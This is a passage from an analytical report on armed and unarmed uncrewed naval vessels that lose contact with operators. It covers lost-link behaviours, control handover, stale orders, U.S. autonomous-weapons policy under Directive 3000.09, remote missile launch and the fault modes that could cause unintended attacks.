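The greater danger is that the situation changes while the ship is out of contact. A ceasefire may begin, or a friendly submarine may enter the patrol box, and nobody can update the ship's orders. The ship may then follow those orders exactly, long after its commander would have changed them. Giving the orders an end time and a boundary limits this danger but does not remove it.

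Letting another station take over can restore control, as it did for Fire Scout. But an attacker could jam the destroyer's link and then pose as the replacement station, so the autonomous ship must check a new station's credentials at least as carefully as it checked the old one's.

A commander would probably combine these behaviours and set them for each mission, because no single default, including "continue", would suit every mission. A surveillance vessel in open ocean might continue its patrol for 12 hours, head for a rendezvous, circle there for a day and then sail home. If the vessel were patrolling beside another country's territorial sea, the commander might prefer it to turn away from the coast as soon as it lost the link.

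### Avoiding collisions without radar

All of these behaviours depend on the ship keeping clear of other vessels with no operator to correct a mistake. The Navy wanted MASC vessels to do this in poor visibility and "in scenarios where radio frequency (RF) emissions are not permitted". The vessels also had to sort contacts into the categories that COLREGS uses, without help. The wording does not make clear whether a vessel had to cope with both conditions at once, which is the hardest case.

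A ship that must not transmit cannot use radar, which works by transmitting. It also cannot broadcast its position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but it can still receive AIS broadcasts from merchant ships. Fishing boats and warships may not be broadcasting, so the ship has to rely mainly on cameras, infrared sensors and microphones to find them.

A camera can accurately measure the bearing to an approaching vessel, and COLREGS treats a steady compass bearing as a sign that the two vessels may collide. A camera can also recognise the lights and shapes that mark a trawler with its nets out, which radar cannot. But a single camera is poor at measuring distance and detects almost nothing in fog. If a USV at 25 knots meets a ship coming the other way at 15 knots, and the USV's cameras first detect the ship one nautical mile away, the USV has 90 seconds before they meet.

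COLREGS requires ships to travel at a speed that is safe for the visibility. A USV in thick fog with its radar off should therefore slow down sharply, and may fall behind the ships it is meant to accompany. It could instead switch its radar on, but that would reveal its position. "Safely continue the mission" does not specify whether to sacrifice safety, speed or silence. An officer aboard could weigh them at the time, but if a USV may lose its link, its commander has to decide beforehand and include the decision in the order.

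### Passing control between stations

Handing control of a ship from one station to another is routine when every link works. In 2025 the Navy did it throughout an Atlantic crossing by Lightfish, a small solar-powered boat that left South Carolina on 30 June and reached Portugal on 9 September. *Success at Sea* (Hagen, 2025) reports that control passed between the Navy's numbered fleets, its regional commands, at least twice a day, which comes to roughly 140 handovers.

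The crossing showed that watch teams in different commands can share control of one vessel for months, but the boat was small and the handovers were scheduled between two working stations. Hagen gives no figures for failed handovers or lost links. Taking over a large ship from a destroyer that has just stopped communicating is different, because the destroyer cannot confirm that it has given up control.

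*Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a handover system designed with the Portuguese Army in mind. A commander issues each control station a credential, a signed digital permit that states which vehicle the station may contact, what it may order and when the permit expires. To change controllers, the commander can cancel the old station's credential and connect the new station. If both stations are already connected, the commander can instead limit the old station to monitoring and give control to the new one.

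Over Wi-Fi, cancelling and reconnecting took about 0.3 seconds, and swapping permissions took less than 0.1 seconds. When the commander's link to the stations ran over tactical radios, either method took about one to two seconds. These times exclude human steps such as deciding to hand over and pressing the button. A Microsoft Surface computer stood in for the vehicle, and its link stayed on Wi-Fi throughout, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly a handover would work on a ship with a failing satellite link.

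A ship that is out of contact cannot receive notice that a credential has been cancelled, which is a weakness in any system of this kind. If the enemy captures a control station, the ship will continue to accept that station's credential until it expires. Short lifetimes limit this risk, but if the ship is out of contact for a week, its legitimate station's credential may expire too. In the system Rebolo and colleagues built, a vehicle also refuses new credentials unless it holds an up-to-date list of cancelled ones, so after a long enough silence it would need a new list before it could accept any new station.

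Only one commander can issue credentials in that system, which Rebolo and colleagues acknowledge is a single point of failure. They propose letting deputies issue credentials within set limits. If only the destroyer held this authority, the navy would lose it if the ship were lost. The navy would therefore have to arrange, before the mission began, for a second ship or a shore station to be able to take over.

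Two stations can also give orders at once. Suppose the destroyer loses its satellite terminal but can still reach the USV by direct radio. Officers ashore hear nothing from the destroyer, assume it has been disabled or sunk, and take control of the USV by satellite. The destroyer then orders the USV north while the shore station orders it south, both with valid credentials. If the software follows the latest order, the USV may turn back and forth.

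One remedy is to number each period of control. The destroyer's orders carry the number 7, and when the shore station takes over, its orders carry the number 8. From then on, the software rejects any order marked 7 and tells the destroyer why. This ensures that only one station is in command, but that station may not be the better informed. The destroyer's crew may be able to see a ferry that nobody ashore knows about. Designers could let any authorised station order the ship to stop, even when it is not in command, but an enemy who captured one station could then halt every vessel that station can reach.

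### Orders that arrive too late

Gateways and radios often store messages they cannot deliver and send them later, so a USV may receive outdated orders when its link returns. For example, an officer might order the USV at 14:00 to close with an unknown vessel, then cancel the order at 14:05 after learning that the vessel is a foreign coastguard ship. The link is down from 13:59 to 15:00. If the stored messages arrive in the wrong order, or the cancellation is lost, the USV will set off towards the coastguard ship nearly an hour after the officer cancelled the order.

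Numbering orders and giving them expiry times should stop the ship from acting on old ones, provided the software applies both properly. It has to check the expiry time when it carries out an order as well as when the order arrives. An order received at 13:50 to turn at 16:00 is current when it arrives, but the commander may have cancelled it after contact was lost. Expiry times also depend on the ship's clock. Many ships set their clocks by GPS, and an attacker who falsifies the GPS signal might make an old order look current.

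How long an order should stay valid depends on its purpose. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (Paine, Bizyaeva and Benjamin, 2025) describes experiments that used a very short limit. Ten small boats sent each other a message once a second to help divide up tasks such as patrolling and intercepting intruders. A boat ignored a neighbour's input if it had received nothing new from that neighbour for two seconds. The researchers recorded no significant communication problems, and attributed this to the two-second rule and the small size of the messages.

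The two-second limit worked because each message replaced the last and another was due within a second. On a link with 10% random loss, a boat would drop a neighbour's input hundreds of times a day and usually pick it up again with the next message. The boats also typically patrolled at only about one metre per second, so little changed in two seconds. An operator's order to a ship, however, may be sent only once, and a two-second limit could discard valid orders delayed by a satellite link with several relays.

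The Portuguese system rejects messages more than 400 milliseconds old, mainly to stop an attacker from recording an order and sending it again. That limit would be too short for some ships. The tactical radios in the tests took about 400 milliseconds to deliver a message one way, which left almost no margin, although the system lost only about 1% of messages at worst.

How long an order stays valid should depend on the harm it could do if the ship carried it out late. An order to approach another vessel should expire within minutes, because the other vessel will have moved and the reason for approaching it may no longer apply. An order to stay out of an area can remain valid until someone cancels it. An order to stop is usually safe to obey late, but a ship that receives it an hour after it was sent may by then be in the middle of a shipping lane, where stopping could be dangerous.

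## Who decides to fire when no operator can be reached?

For American ships, the public rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest published version (2023) requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sorts weapons by who picks the target and requires senior officials to approve some of them, but it does not forbid any type of weapon.

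The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2016, American diplomats at the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That gives little help to a programmer who has to decide what a jammed ship may do, but the terms the directive does define are more useful.

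### How the directive applies to a ship

The directive does not cover unarmed vessels, so it did not apply to Seahawk, which was delivered unarmed in 2021. Putting a container of missiles aboard would bring the ship under the directive.

An armed ship counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator selects either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. A type of vessel is not a specific group, so the classification depends partly on the ship's orders. An officer who orders a USV to sink three missile boats that the destroyer has tracked since morning is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the order is to sink any missile boat that enters the patrol box, the same ship is an autonomous weapon, because its software determines which contacts are missile boats. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, considers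 this definition the most significant clarification in the new text (Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*).

Most U.S. autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Pentagon's research chief in the first review and its acquisition chief in the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. A substantial change in the software, targets or operating environment requires a new review, so approval for a ship in the open ocean might not cover the same ship in a strait full of fishing boats.

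The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, three officials had to request a waiver together, and it could not remove the legal review. Now any one of four officials can request a waiver. The waiver paragraph no longer rules out waiving the legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry one out. Congress added a provision on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA.

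The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have been through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any uncrewed ship is among them.

Some weapons are exempt from the review. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. Another, added in 2023, covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. Scharre points out that the Pentagon can now put a supervised defensive system like Aegis, which protects crewed warships from missiles and aircraft, on an uncrewed ship without the senior approval that the 2012 directive required.

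### The lost-communications rule of 2012

The first version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 version does not contain this rule.

The 2023 text keeps part of the rule indirectly, because a weapon that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review unless an exemption applies. Senior officials could already approve weapons that fell outside the 2012 rule, so it was not an absolute ban.

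But the directive no longer explicitly requires designers to prevent this failure. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to act autonomously. A ship designed to hold fire would meet that condition even if its lost-link software contained a fault. The directive still requires designers to minimise failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications. That is much broader than the old rule, which a test team could check directly by cutting the link with no target selected and seeing whether the weapon tried to fire.

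Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The removal of an old limit received less attention. Scharre annotated the new text in detail and did not mention the removal, but he meant to flag only the most significant changes and may have thought the definitions already covered the point.

### Firing a missile from another ship

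In a remote launch, the destroyer holds the target track and its crew decides whether to fire, while the USV carries the missile. A simplified version has seven steps, though real systems may combine some of them.

| Step | Where it happens | What a broken link between the ships stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build a track of the target | Destroyer, using its own and other sensors | Only the USV's contribution to the track |
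| 2. Select the target and a missile | Destroyer | Nothing yet, but the chosen missile may be out of reach |
| 3. Send the engagement order | Destroyer to USV | The order, so the USV has no target |
| 4. Prepare the missile and report it ready | USV | The report, so the officer does not know the missile is ready |
| 5. Send the release command | Destroyer to USV | The launch, if the design requires a separate command |
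| 6. Launch and report | USV | The report, so the officer may not know the missile has gone |
| 7. Update the missile in flight | Destroyer, aircraft or USV to missile | Nothing, unless the updates pass through the USV |

The engagement order should include the target's position, course and speed, the time of the last measurement, and an expiry time. Suppose the target is 80 nautical miles from the USV and moving at 25 knots. A missile flying at 480 knots takes ten minutes to get there, during which the target can travel more than four nautical miles in any direction. In-flight updates correct for this movement. Without them, the missile has to find the target with its own sensor and may find another ship first.

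After a failure at step 6, the officer cannot tell whether the missile never launched or it launched and the report was lost. Sending the release command again could fire a second missile. Numbered orders prevent this, as they do for repeated steering commands, but the weapon-control software must keep its record of completed orders even if it restarts.

Suppliers must define their terms the same way, as with the edge of the patrol box. If one supplier uses "release" to mean permission to fire when conditions are right, and another uses it to mean fire now, a message that arrives intact can still cause the wrong action. The USV Ranger's test launch of an SM-6 in 2021 is weak evidence of how a remote launch would work under jamming.

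### Before a target is selected

Suppose the armed USV loses its link while on patrol and then detects what looks like an enemy missile boat. No operator has selected the boat as a target, so a semi-autonomous weapon may not fire at it. If the Navy wants the ship to attack such contacts without an operator, the ship is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review, because hunting for enemy boats is hard to describe as defending the vessel.

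The directive does not cover what the ship may do short of firing. The ship could follow the boat, point a targeting radar at it or power up a missile, and the boat's captain might treat any of these as preparation for an attack. A programmer would need separate orders for each action.

An officer might also try to avoid the problem by selecting a "group" of targets before the link fails. The three boats that the destroyer has been tracking would qualify as a group, but "all hostile vessels north of this line" would not. That phrase describes a class of target, and the software would have to identify which vessels belong to it.

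### After selection but before launch

Suppose the officer has selected one missile boat as the target and the USV has received the engagement order, but the link fails before the release command arrives. If the design requires that command, the missile stays in its launcher.

However, the directive does not require a separate release command. A semi-autonomous weapon may control the "timing of when to fire", provided an operator has chosen the target. The officer could therefore order the USV to attack that boat once the boat came within range, and the USV could launch an hour later with no working link. The 2012 rule would also have allowed this, because a person had already selected the target.

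Small drones already use a version of this method to get through jamming. Many drones in the war in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Just Security reports that the drones Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their course after losing contact with their pilots, although operators had picked the final targets on their screens.

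These cases are easier than a missile launch from a ship. A drone 500 metres from its target can keep the target on camera and reach it in a few seconds. A USV targeting a vessel beyond its horizon may have only a position sent by the destroyer. At 25 knots, the target could be anywhere in a circle of about 55 square nautical miles after ten minutes, and of nearly 2,000 after an hour. The larger the circle, the more other ships it is likely to contain, and the more the weapon itself has to identify the officer's intended target.

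It is unclear when this search becomes a new selection. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The question is whether the drones may then look for individual tanks that seem to belong to it. A flotilla that splits up and mixes with fishing boats poses the same problem. The directive limits attacks to a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, but it doesn't specify how many minutes a selection remains valid. With the link down, a ship that reaches the limit cannot ask for further instructions, so it has to break off.

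The officer also cannot call off the attack. The USV will treat the boat as its target until the order expires, even if the boat's crew has surrendered.

### During an attack on the uncrewed ship

A missile attack leaves much less time. If the USV's radar is 12 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of five metres, the radar can first detect it about 13 nautical miles away. The missile then arrives in about 80 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, or about 34 seconds at 700 metres per second. If jamming began when the missile appeared and the USV waited 60 seconds before declaring a lost link, the faster missile would hit it before its lost-link behaviour started.

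The directive's exemption for defending uncrewed vessels, which seems written for this case, covers only "operator-supervised" weapons. These must be designed so that operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon system fails. The directive counts jamming and degraded communications as failures, so on a strict reading, operators must be able to stop the weapon even while the link is jammed. They can't do that on a ship with nobody aboard and no other link, so the weapon would have to stop firing when the link failed or go through senior review as a weapon that can fight unsupervised.

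The definition concerns a weapon's design, so the Navy could also read it more loosely and argue that a weapon with a working stop command qualifies even when jamming blocks that command. The directive does not settle which reading is correct. This problem rarely arises on a crewed ship, because someone aboard can switch the weapon off.

The exemption may also cover much more than shooting down missiles. The equivalent exemption for crewed ships is limited to local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but Scharre notes that the exemption for uncrewed vessels has no such limit. The targets must be equipment, but his examples include aircraft and vehicles, which may have people in them. The text might therefore allow an uncrewed ship to fire on a crewed boat that comes too close, or to fire in defence of another uncrewed vessel some distance away.

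The Navy's rules of engagement, which govern when it may use force, could be stricter in all three cases. The directive requires commanders to follow them, but the detailed rules are largely secret.

### Orders that a computer can check

A ship can follow these limits only if its software can apply them. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018), by Don Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, proposes a way to write such orders. People use a fixed vocabulary to write the mission as a set of tasks, with constraints on what the vessel may do. Each task can succeed, fail or run into a constraint, and the orders specify what the vessel should do next in each case. Before the mission, software checks the orders for contradictions against a formal description of the vocabulary.

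For the patrolling USV, a rule on firing might have four conditions, all of which must be true:

1. The target is on the list that an officer approved.
2. The order has not expired.
3. The target is inside the permitted area.
4. A release command for this target has arrived.

If the link fails before the release command arrives, the fourth condition stays false and the ship cannot fire. Delegating authority in advance means deleting that condition or replacing it with one the ship can check without an operator, such as "the target is within range". Because the order spells out its conditions, everyone who approves it can see the delegation.

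Software can also check whether any sequence of events could bypass the rule. Suppose the link can be connected, degraded, lost or recovering, and the missile can be off, preparing, ready, released or launched. That makes 20 combinations, few enough for software to check every change between them. The check could show whether any sequence, including one with a restart or a late message, leads to a launch without a release command. This would restore much of what the 2012 rule required, in a form engineers could test.

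But the check covers only the logic. If the perception software mistakes a trawler for the boat on the officer's list, all four conditions can register as true even though the attack is wrong. Words such as "hostile" are also hard to write as conditions, which is a reason to limit the ship to targets and areas that a person can specify precisely.

### Combat use in 2026

The American strike on Bandar Abbas in July 2026, which used three Corsair boats, was a simpler case than that of a missile ship on patrol. The target was a maintenance facility, which does not move, so planners could have selected it before the boats left. If they did, the boats were semi-autonomous weapons under the directive, whether operators steered them all the way or onboard software took over for the last part of the trip. Losing the link would not have changed this classification unless a boat could switch to another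 target.

The Pentagon has made only general statements about human control. In June, an official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The statement came before the strike and did not mention boats.

A person in the loop may also have little time to think. The US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. That is about one every 90 seconds, though many people may have been reviewing them at once. An officer on a destroyer that controls a dozen armed USVs could face similar time pressure. The weapons would still count as semi-autonomous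 because the officer would formally select each target, even if that meant approving a list drawn up by software.

Future policy may allow more than the official's statement suggests. NDTV reports that new targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Operators could not monitor such a system on a ship that had lost its link. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Both passages are in a chapter on the future, and neither authorises any particular weapon.

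### The directive under revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but IANS reported that the new version had not appeared by late that month. The 2023 text was still the public standard at that point.

US senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an adversary might trigger an incident by manipulating a weapon that the military had fielded too quickly. If a ship gains authority to fire when it loses contact, an adversary might be able to trigger such an incident just by jamming the ship's communications.

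Others want changes to the definitions. Just Security argues for tightening "specific target group" so that commanders know how far a weapon may search for a group that has scattered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as the weapon system. This would suit remote launch, because the launcher on the USV may simply carry out commands while software on the destroyer finds, ranks and proposes targets. A review of the launcher alone would miss the software that makes most of the choices. But a chain of many ships, aircraft and programs changes constantly, so officials would have to decide which changes require a new review.

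In June, the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgement but largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require fail-safes that allow manual control when an enemy jams or deceives an autonomous system. The bill qualifies this with "when appropriate given system design", which may exempt uncrewed ships altogether. Nobody can manually control a jammed uncrewed ship unless a second link survives, so a fail-safe that works without an operator, such as locking the launcher, would be more useful.

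*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exclusions for time-critical defence. This might help the overworked officer on the destroyer, but it doesn't help when a ship has lost its link, because the request for a decision cannot reach the operator.

### Rules outside the United States

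Other countries mostly set their rules for the armed forces as a whole. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. France's defence ethics committee advised in 2021 against fully autonomous lethal weapons, but accepted partly autonomous ones under human command. Both positions leave room for argument about whether a ship that has lost contact may fire, because human involvement could mean approving each shot or choosing a target and an area before the ship sails.

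No treaty covers this situation. The Congressional Research Service notes that countries have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons for international talks. At a UN meeting in Geneva in September 2026, the United States and Russia got a draft text changed so that it no longer required people to review AI-selected targets before an attack, IANS reported. The draft still called for human control and judgement. In November, governments gave themselves two more years to produce proposals, which could be binding or voluntary, according to Mother Jones.

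### Whether to delegate authority in advance

The case for letting an uncrewed ship fire without contact is strong in a major war. If the ship can never do so, an enemy can use a jammer to disarm it, or a whole group of ships that share a satellite service. The Navy could then not use the extra magazines it wants when its crewed ships most needed them. An enemy might also capture a ship that cannot defend itself, along with its missiles. Navies already accept some weapons that act with no one able to stop them. A naval mine, which the directive does not cover, can sink a ship months after a crew laid the mine.

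The main argument against delegation is that a lost link is a poor reason to give a ship more authority. A lost link shows only that messages have stopped, which can happen many times a day on an unreliable connection. If the boats in the August 2025 Starlink outage had been armed and programmed to choose their own targets after losing contact, all of them would have been free to fire at the same time. An enemy that wanted an incident could cut the links deliberately to produce the same result.

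A ship's authority to fire should not expand when the link fails. A commander can grant that authority beforehand for particular targets, times and places, and the grant should apply whether or not the ship is in contact. The Navy might be able to record such grants in its planned "Delegated Autonomy Levels" if it extends those levels to weapons.

The risk depends heavily on the target. The ship needs little judgement to attack a fixed military site that an officer has already selected, although the order still needs an expiry time in case the war ends first. Shooting down a missile is also easier to justify, because very few civilian objects fly just above the sea at 300 metres per second and a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. Letting the ship choose among crewed vessels is much harder to defend, at least where merchant ships and fishing boats are present. Many of them look like possible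 targets on radar, and nobody can correct the ship if it chooses wrongly.

Without this last kind of authority, a jammed ship still has some military value. It can attack targets selected before it entered the jammed area, or move until it regains contact. The jammer also has to keep transmitting, which helps other forces find it. A commander can keep a crewed ship within direct radio range, but that exposes sailors to the danger that uncrewed ships were supposed to spare them.

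## How could a fault lead to an attack nobody intended?

If the armed USV in the patrol box fires a missile at the trawler, its software must have classified the trawler as a target. The USV must also have had an authorisation that covered such a target, or its software must have wrongly registered one. And nobody stopped the attack in time. Getting any one of these right would have saved the trawler. A lost link mainly affects the last of these, because it can leave nobody able to stop the attack.

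An example with invented numbers shows how much a human operator can reduce the risk. Take a ship whose weapon fires unless an operator stops it. Suppose its software mistakes 1 in 1,000 harmless vessels for an enemy, the ship is authorised to attack the supposed enemy in 1 in 10 of those cases, and operators catch nine errors in ten. The chance of a wrong attack is then 1 in 100,000 for each harmless vessel the ship meets. If it meets 100 such vessels a day, that is about one wrong attack every 1,000 days. When the link is down, operators can't stop any of these attacks, so the rate rises tenfold, to about one every 100 days.

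How far the risk rises depends on how good the operators were:

| Share of wrong attacks that operators stop | Risk with the link down, compared with a working link |
|---|---|
| None | The same |
| Half | 2 times as high |
| 9 in 10 | 10 times as high |
| 99 in 100 | 100 times as high |

These multiples apply only while the link is down. If the link fails at random 1% of the time, the average risk rises by 9%. If an enemy jams it half the time, the average risk is 5.5 times as high.

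If a ship needs an operator's approval for every shot, losing the link should reduce its risk of an unintended attack to zero. It can then attack the trawler only if a fault makes its software register an approval that nobody gave, or apply an old approval to the wrong vessel.

The tenfold figure also depends on the ship identifying vessels equally well with and without the link. The ship may do worse without it, because it also loses the destroyer's radar picture. If that raised its misidentification rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, the risk would be 50 times as high as with a working link.

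### Six kinds of fault

The software may mistake one vessel for another. Image-recognition software learns from examples, and one scenario in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) involves a ship that attacks non-hostile craft because of bad training data. If every missile boat in the examples had box-shaped launchers on its stern, the software might label a trawler stacked with fish crates as a missile boat. An officer on the destroyer could look at the picture and see the crates. Cruz and colleagues also warn that an AI system may choose the wrong action when another system disagrees with it. The destroyer's software may have labelled the vessel correctly, but the USV can't receive that label while the link is down.

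An authorisation may also outlast its purpose if the software handles time incorrectly. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how eight F-22 fighters lost their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. A USV sailing east across that line moves its local date back by a day. If its software recorded expiry times in local time, an authorisation that expired an hour before the crossing would come back into force for 23 hours. Using universal time throughout avoids this particular fault, but testing can miss faults even when their trigger is foreseeable, as it did with the F-22.

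Components can read the same message differently. Radar software gives each contact a track number, and an engagement order might identify its target by that number alone. Suppose the destroyer orders an attack on track 4474, and its software then reassigns the number to a ferry. If the USV looks up 4474 after the change, it will attack the ferry.

Track numbers changed in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the airliner was first track 4474 and later track 4131. About two minutes before the cruiser fired, an operator selected 4474 and got a contact 110 nautical miles away. The timeline does not connect this with the decision to fire, but it shows how a track number can come to refer to a different contact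 within minutes, while people are still using it. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, put shared terminology first in their list of 13 areas of risk for autonomous systems.

Error-checking codes catch nearly all accidental corruption of commands, but not a false order from an intruder inside the control station. Scharre points out that people can refuse an order that makes no sense, such as one to attack their own base. But a USV that receives the destroyer's own position as a target will attack it unless a programmer has forbidden this. An enemy may also be able to trigger an attack without sending any orders. If the USV fires at small boats that approach at high speed, an enemy could send a decoy at high speed beside a passenger launch, putting the launch at risk of being hit.

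Sensors deteriorate, and an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to fix them. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, give the example of a cable that works loose in rough seas, which a sailor could push back in. Weeds and sea life can also clog the intakes that supply cooling water. The computer cabinets on a USV might then overheat, causing the ship to plot a ferry a mile from its true position and fire its missile towards the wrong vessel.

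An overheated cabinet or an unstable power supply can also cut communications. Panter and Falcone note that a power interruption may force the ship to load new encryption keys, and if they fail to load, someone has to fix the problem remotely. A single fault could therefore make the ship worse at identifying targets and cut it off from the people who might notice the problem.

Finally, one software fault may be present on many ships. The Navy has ordered 30 medium vessels from three makers, so a fault in one maker's software might affect ten of them. If all three makers bought the same perception software, a fault in it could affect all 30. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a ship with five million lines would still have between 500 and 2,500 errors. Most would be harmless, but every ship with the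 same code would have the same errors.

### How much damage before someone steps in

Scharre accepts that software may make fewer mistakes than people, but he argues for keeping people involved because of what he calls damage potential, the harm a weapon could do between the start of a failure and the moment someone corrects it. This depends on the weapon's power, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a person takes to intervene.

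He compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to find a friendly radar. Each Harpy can hit only one target, but a drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out, and an armed USV might stay at sea for weeks.

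The danger grows when a fault repeats across a fleet. Ten USVs with one four-missile container each could fire 40 missiles at the wrong targets before anyone restored contact. Ten officers looking at the same trawler would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. Scharre sees this variety as a protection against mass failure.

Requiring a person to approve each attack also creates a break between one attack and the next. An officer who wrongly approves the first missile may recognize the mistake from the result before approving another. Scharre likens this to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

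Sometimes the person can prevent even the first mistake. In April 1999, an American aircrew guided a weapon towards a suspected radar site in Serbia, using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they decided to steer the weapon into an empty field. If the link to the weapon had failed in those last seconds, nobody could have diverted it.

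Scharre describes three designs for an armed vehicle that loses contact. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people approved before the link failed, and may defend itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" vehicle may choose and attack new targets. He thinks the fail-dangerous design might be justified, but doubts that the military needs the fail-deadly one for attack.

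The supervisors' controls on a crewed ship are wired to the weapon, but a stop command to a USV has to travel by radio and pass through software. A hacker who controlled that software could start an attack and block the command to stop it.

### Normal accidents

Better engineering can make each of these faults less likely, but according to the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident" theory, it cannot eliminate accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems have parts that interact in ways their designers did not foresee. In tightly coupled systems, one failure leads to the next so quickly that people have little time to respond.

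Perrow's best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The backup pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and more than two hours to discover the open one.

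A USV on patrol is complex but not always tightly coupled. If its engine overheats, the ship can slow down and wait for help. But once it is preparing to fire, a wrong label, an outdated authorisation and a missing stop command can combine within seconds to cause an unintended attack. Requiring an operator's approval adds time between labelling a target and firing at it. If the ship stops waiting for approval when the link fails, it becomes more tightly coupled while nobody is monitoring it.

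A weakness of the theory is that it does not predict how often accidents will happen. An accident can be inevitable "over a long enough time horizon" and still be rarer than the mistakes crews make today. Engineers cannot easily estimate the rate either. Scharre recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with engineers giving higher chances than managers.

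The US Navy's record suggests that organisations can make a dangerous system much safer. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. After the last of these losses, it began SUBSAFE, a strict programme for checking submarine designs, materials and construction. By 2003, the Navy had lost only one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

Scharre doubts that SUBSAFE's approach would transfer to autonomous weapons across many forces and countries. SUBSAFE also deals with physical hazards such as sea pressure on a hull, whereas a warship's software faces an enemy who will deliberately look for weaknesses. SUBSAFE is therefore a better model for a USV's cooling and wiring than for its choice of targets.

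### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

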